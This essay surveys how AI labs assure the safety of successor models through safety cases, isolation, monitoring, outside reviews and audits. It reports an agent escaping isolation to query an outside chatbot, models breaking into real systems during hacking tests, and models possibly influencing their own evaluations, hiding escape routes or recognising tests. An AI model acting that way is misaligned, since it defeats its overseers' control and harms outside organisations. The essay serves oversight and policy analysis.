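OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) in the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

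The move from research to staff use matters most for the successor. During research, OpenAI keeps a model in an isolated environment because it doesn't think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff use the model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, and it can then help write the next model.

Before this move, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions. It also replays records of past coding work to see how the model behaves. Real records are harder for the model to recognise as a test than invented scenarios, but they contain only the kinds of work earlier models did. OpenAI also assesses *monitorability*, how easily others can tell what a model is doing. A model that writes out its plan to cheat while reasoning is easier to monitor than one that cheats without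 mentioning it.

The isolation failed again after the July breach, on 20 September, when an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the task. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Its monitors now stop a task automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet.

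Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards for dangerous capabilities. Senior management can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal compliance, in some cases covers models used only inside the company, where the risk is that a model will get around oversight.

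### What a safety case contains

In September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", so the company does not claim to meet that standard.

卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that OpenAI's guidelines have the training team write a safety case covering alignment training, isolation and monitoring. A colleague then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the case and estimating the risk separately, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the training run. If someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run.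 The company is still putting these rules into practice.

For the code claim, part of a safety case might look like this:

| Part of the case | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | While staff use the successor for research, the software that runs it never writes outside P. |
| Argument | A proof covers every input, and staff can run only the exact file that the proof is about. |
| Evidence | Two separately written checkers accept the proof. A cryptographic fingerprint shows that the installed file is the one in the proof. |
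| Assumptions | The processor behaves as the proof's model describes. P excludes every place where a write could do harm. |
| Dissent | The software can ask another service to write outside P on its behalf. |
| Response | The team blocks requests to other services and requires a new proof that includes the block. |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Someone finds a flaw in a checker, or the installed file changes. |

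The dissent in this example describes a gap in the specification that neither proof checker could have detected. The response changes both the system and the document, and the developers can check the change.

A case for the conduct claim would be much weaker. Suppose the team reports 3,000 independent test conversations with no deception. By the 3/n rule, this supports a failure rate below about 0.1% in similar conversations. The dissenter objects that the successor may have recognised the tests, and the team can't show whether it did. The leaders must then veto the run, accept the risk or replace the claim with a narrower one, such as that the software logs every command the successor runs.

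The veto lets one reviewer stop the run, but all the reviewers work for a company that wants the run to go ahead. To counter this, OpenAI wants the leaders responsible for a run to be held accountable in their performance reviews for its safety case and any incident, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). This gives the leaders more reason to guard against failures that people will notice than against failures that would stay hidden.

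In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026), safety engineers argue that AI companies' safety cases fall short of practice in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI partly agrees, and says the complexity added by each new level of capability makes the same rigour hard to achieve. This explains the weaker evidence but doesn't justify letting the company judge its own case. A nuclear operator, by contrast, normally needs an outside regulator's approval before starting a reactor.

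Under the guidelines, developers should also be able to trace everything a model did in training later systems, such as writing data or grading answers, in case they discover afterward that it was misaligned. If the model graded 40,000 answers, for instance, developers could discard those grades and repeat the affected training. They need to know which model produced the data because a model can pass on traits through harmless-looking text.

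### Risk reports and a commitment to pause

Anthropic relies more on periodic reports about its models as a group. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets rules for the contents, publication and outside review of these risk reports. The August report described the situation as of 15 July, so it could not show whether a model that staff began using after that date was safe.

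Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy was clearer about what would happen if the safeguards were not ready. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic substantially changed the policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that the change broke promises people had relied on in important decisions, and describes the new policy's basic principle as flexibility.

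A company that sets its tests years in advance may find that they measure the wrong thing, which is a reason to allow flexibility. But if it can change the standard after seeing the results, it can also avoid a costly pause. Flexibility would be easier to trust if an outside body had power over the standard.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. According to Anthropic, since April the Trust has been able to request outside review of risk reports, and reviewers have needed its approval. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report when it came out. METR reviewed parts of that report anyway.

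Google DeepMind also uses safety cases. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a company governance body must find the case adequate before the general release of a model that reaches a "critical capability level". That version also extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, so the company could review such a model before it helps build its successor.

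### When models help evaluate models

Models already take part in their own evaluation. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic disclosed that staff short of time had used the model to debug the software for evaluating it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own results, though it did not think Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals of that kind. But evidence about a model's goals comes partly from evaluations, so developers also need evidence that the model had no way to influence.

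Anthropic later used Claude in a much larger investigation of Claude's misconduct. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

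An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. It missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, including the fourth case. Anthropic noticed this set only while gathering records for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four cases and no others that were as serious.

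The larger search found all four known cases, which is a useful check on the method, much like finding planted flaws. But a search that catches only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴) if the cases were independent. They weren't fully independent, because all four came from tests built by the same partner. The search could also have missed a case if the first scan didn't flag it or if Claude misjudged the transcript. The search is therefore good evidence that similar break-ins were rare, but weaker evidence about other kinds of misconduct.

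日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models constantly try to break out of the isolated research environment, so that staff can repair the weaknesses the models find. This task suits an untrusted model fairly well because people can confirm any escape route it reports, but a scheming model could hide one.

The safety case guidelines recommend that agents find and repair faulty training tasks, such as those that let a model score well by cheating. An agent that repairs these tasks helps decide what the successor learns. It could leave a loophole, by mistake or on purpose, that the successor might learn to exploit. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, evaluation and internal use. Investigators could use these records to trace a fault back to the agent, but only after noticing the fault.

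### What outside reviewers can see

METR's access to Anthropic grew during 2026. For a review in March, METR (2026) read an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage Anthropic's work. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR reports seeing five passages withheld from the public and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and receiving answers to more than two dozen questions. METR was still reviewing Anthropic's argument rather than building its own from the underlying evidence.

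For their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the August report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if a company did veto a review, readers would be unlikely to learn of it.

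METR's longer assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research used much more evidence. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes METR's access as similar to an employee's. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company over eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use.

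METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its AI, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

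The terms of this assessment allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, since publishing research methods could speed up the race that the review was meant to examine. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. A second reviewer with the same access could test METR's judgement without making the evidence public.

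Anthropic's August risk report shows how much access can matter. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below a factor of two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public statement, though not false, made that threshold seem further away than the private evidence did.

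OpenAI has started a similar arrangement, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The protocol includes rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could use. If the problem is a flawed safety argument, the delay should have a fixed limit, and the company should not use the successor in the meantime.

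Outside reviewers have already found problems that matter for a successor. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found vulnerabilities in the version in use up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not confirmed this. A system may change soon after an outside review, so reviewers need to return after the repairs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt regular outside assessments of companies' internal use of AI.

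### Auditors, waiting periods and thresholds

Outside review may soon become more common in the United States. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement carries out the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know the standards. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedure even if the procedure could not detect a scheming successor.

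Some companies also want binding rules. OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements, along with California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. METR's assessment at Anthropic took 78 days, so this would leave time for one serious outside review. People could also use the time to attack a proof checker or repeat small experiments. But a hidden trigger could easily go unnoticed for 90 days, so the wait is useful only for the checks people carry out during it.

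How much the wait slows a company depends on how quickly it builds new generations. If it would otherwise build a much stronger model every nine months, a full 90-day wait would stretch that to about a year, so it would build three generations in three years instead of four. A rival that did not wait could pull ahead, so Amodei proposes making the wait a legal requirement.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. The concern is reasonable, because a company worth over a trillion dollars can afford auditors and delays that a new competitor can't. But a rule could help its supporters and still reduce risk. Lawmakers could limit the advantage by applying the rule only to the most capable models and by not letting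 the companies or the auditors they choose write the standard.

OpenAI has proposed thresholds instead of a fixed wait. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would agree on thresholds for how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The thresholds would rise as confidence in safety improved. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it has not said where the threshold should be or what would count as passing.

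A threshold suits the problem better than a fixed number of days because it can make a company wait until the evidence exists. But its usefulness depends on how well the company can measure what matters. OpenAI suggests using several tests, including *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity may help track general progress, but it doesn't show whether a model is honest. The dispute over Anthropic's early-warning threshold also shows that a company and its reviewer can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, even when they have seen the same data.

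### Which methods are in use

Judging by public information, companies rely mainly on testing and monitoring. They use parts of the other methods, but rarely in the form that would give the strongest evidence about a successor.

| Method | What people do now | What remains a proposal or an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the successor | Companies test models before wider use, and outsiders test some of them | Tests that a scheming successor could not recognise |
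| Proofs about software | Claude has proved narrow properties of 123 open-source libraries | Refusing to run a successor unless its software comes with a proof |
| Proofs about weights | Researchers prove properties of small networks | Proofs of honesty or of the absence of hidden behaviour in a leading model |
| Re-derivation | METR makes its own estimates from company data | A second party retraining a leading successor to check it |
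| Cross-examination | OpenAI is introducing dissent reports, and models review other models' transcripts | A safety case that relies on debate before a weaker judge |
| Deference | Companies delegate some monitoring and code review to AI | Letting a designer approve its own successor |

Some of these gaps would cost much less to close than others. A company could start requiring proofs for small, critical parts of the software that runs its models, because AI can already produce such proofs. It could also have another company's model write a dissent report before giving a successor access to its code. Retraining a leading model would cost far more, and nobody can currently prove that the model is honest, however much they spend.
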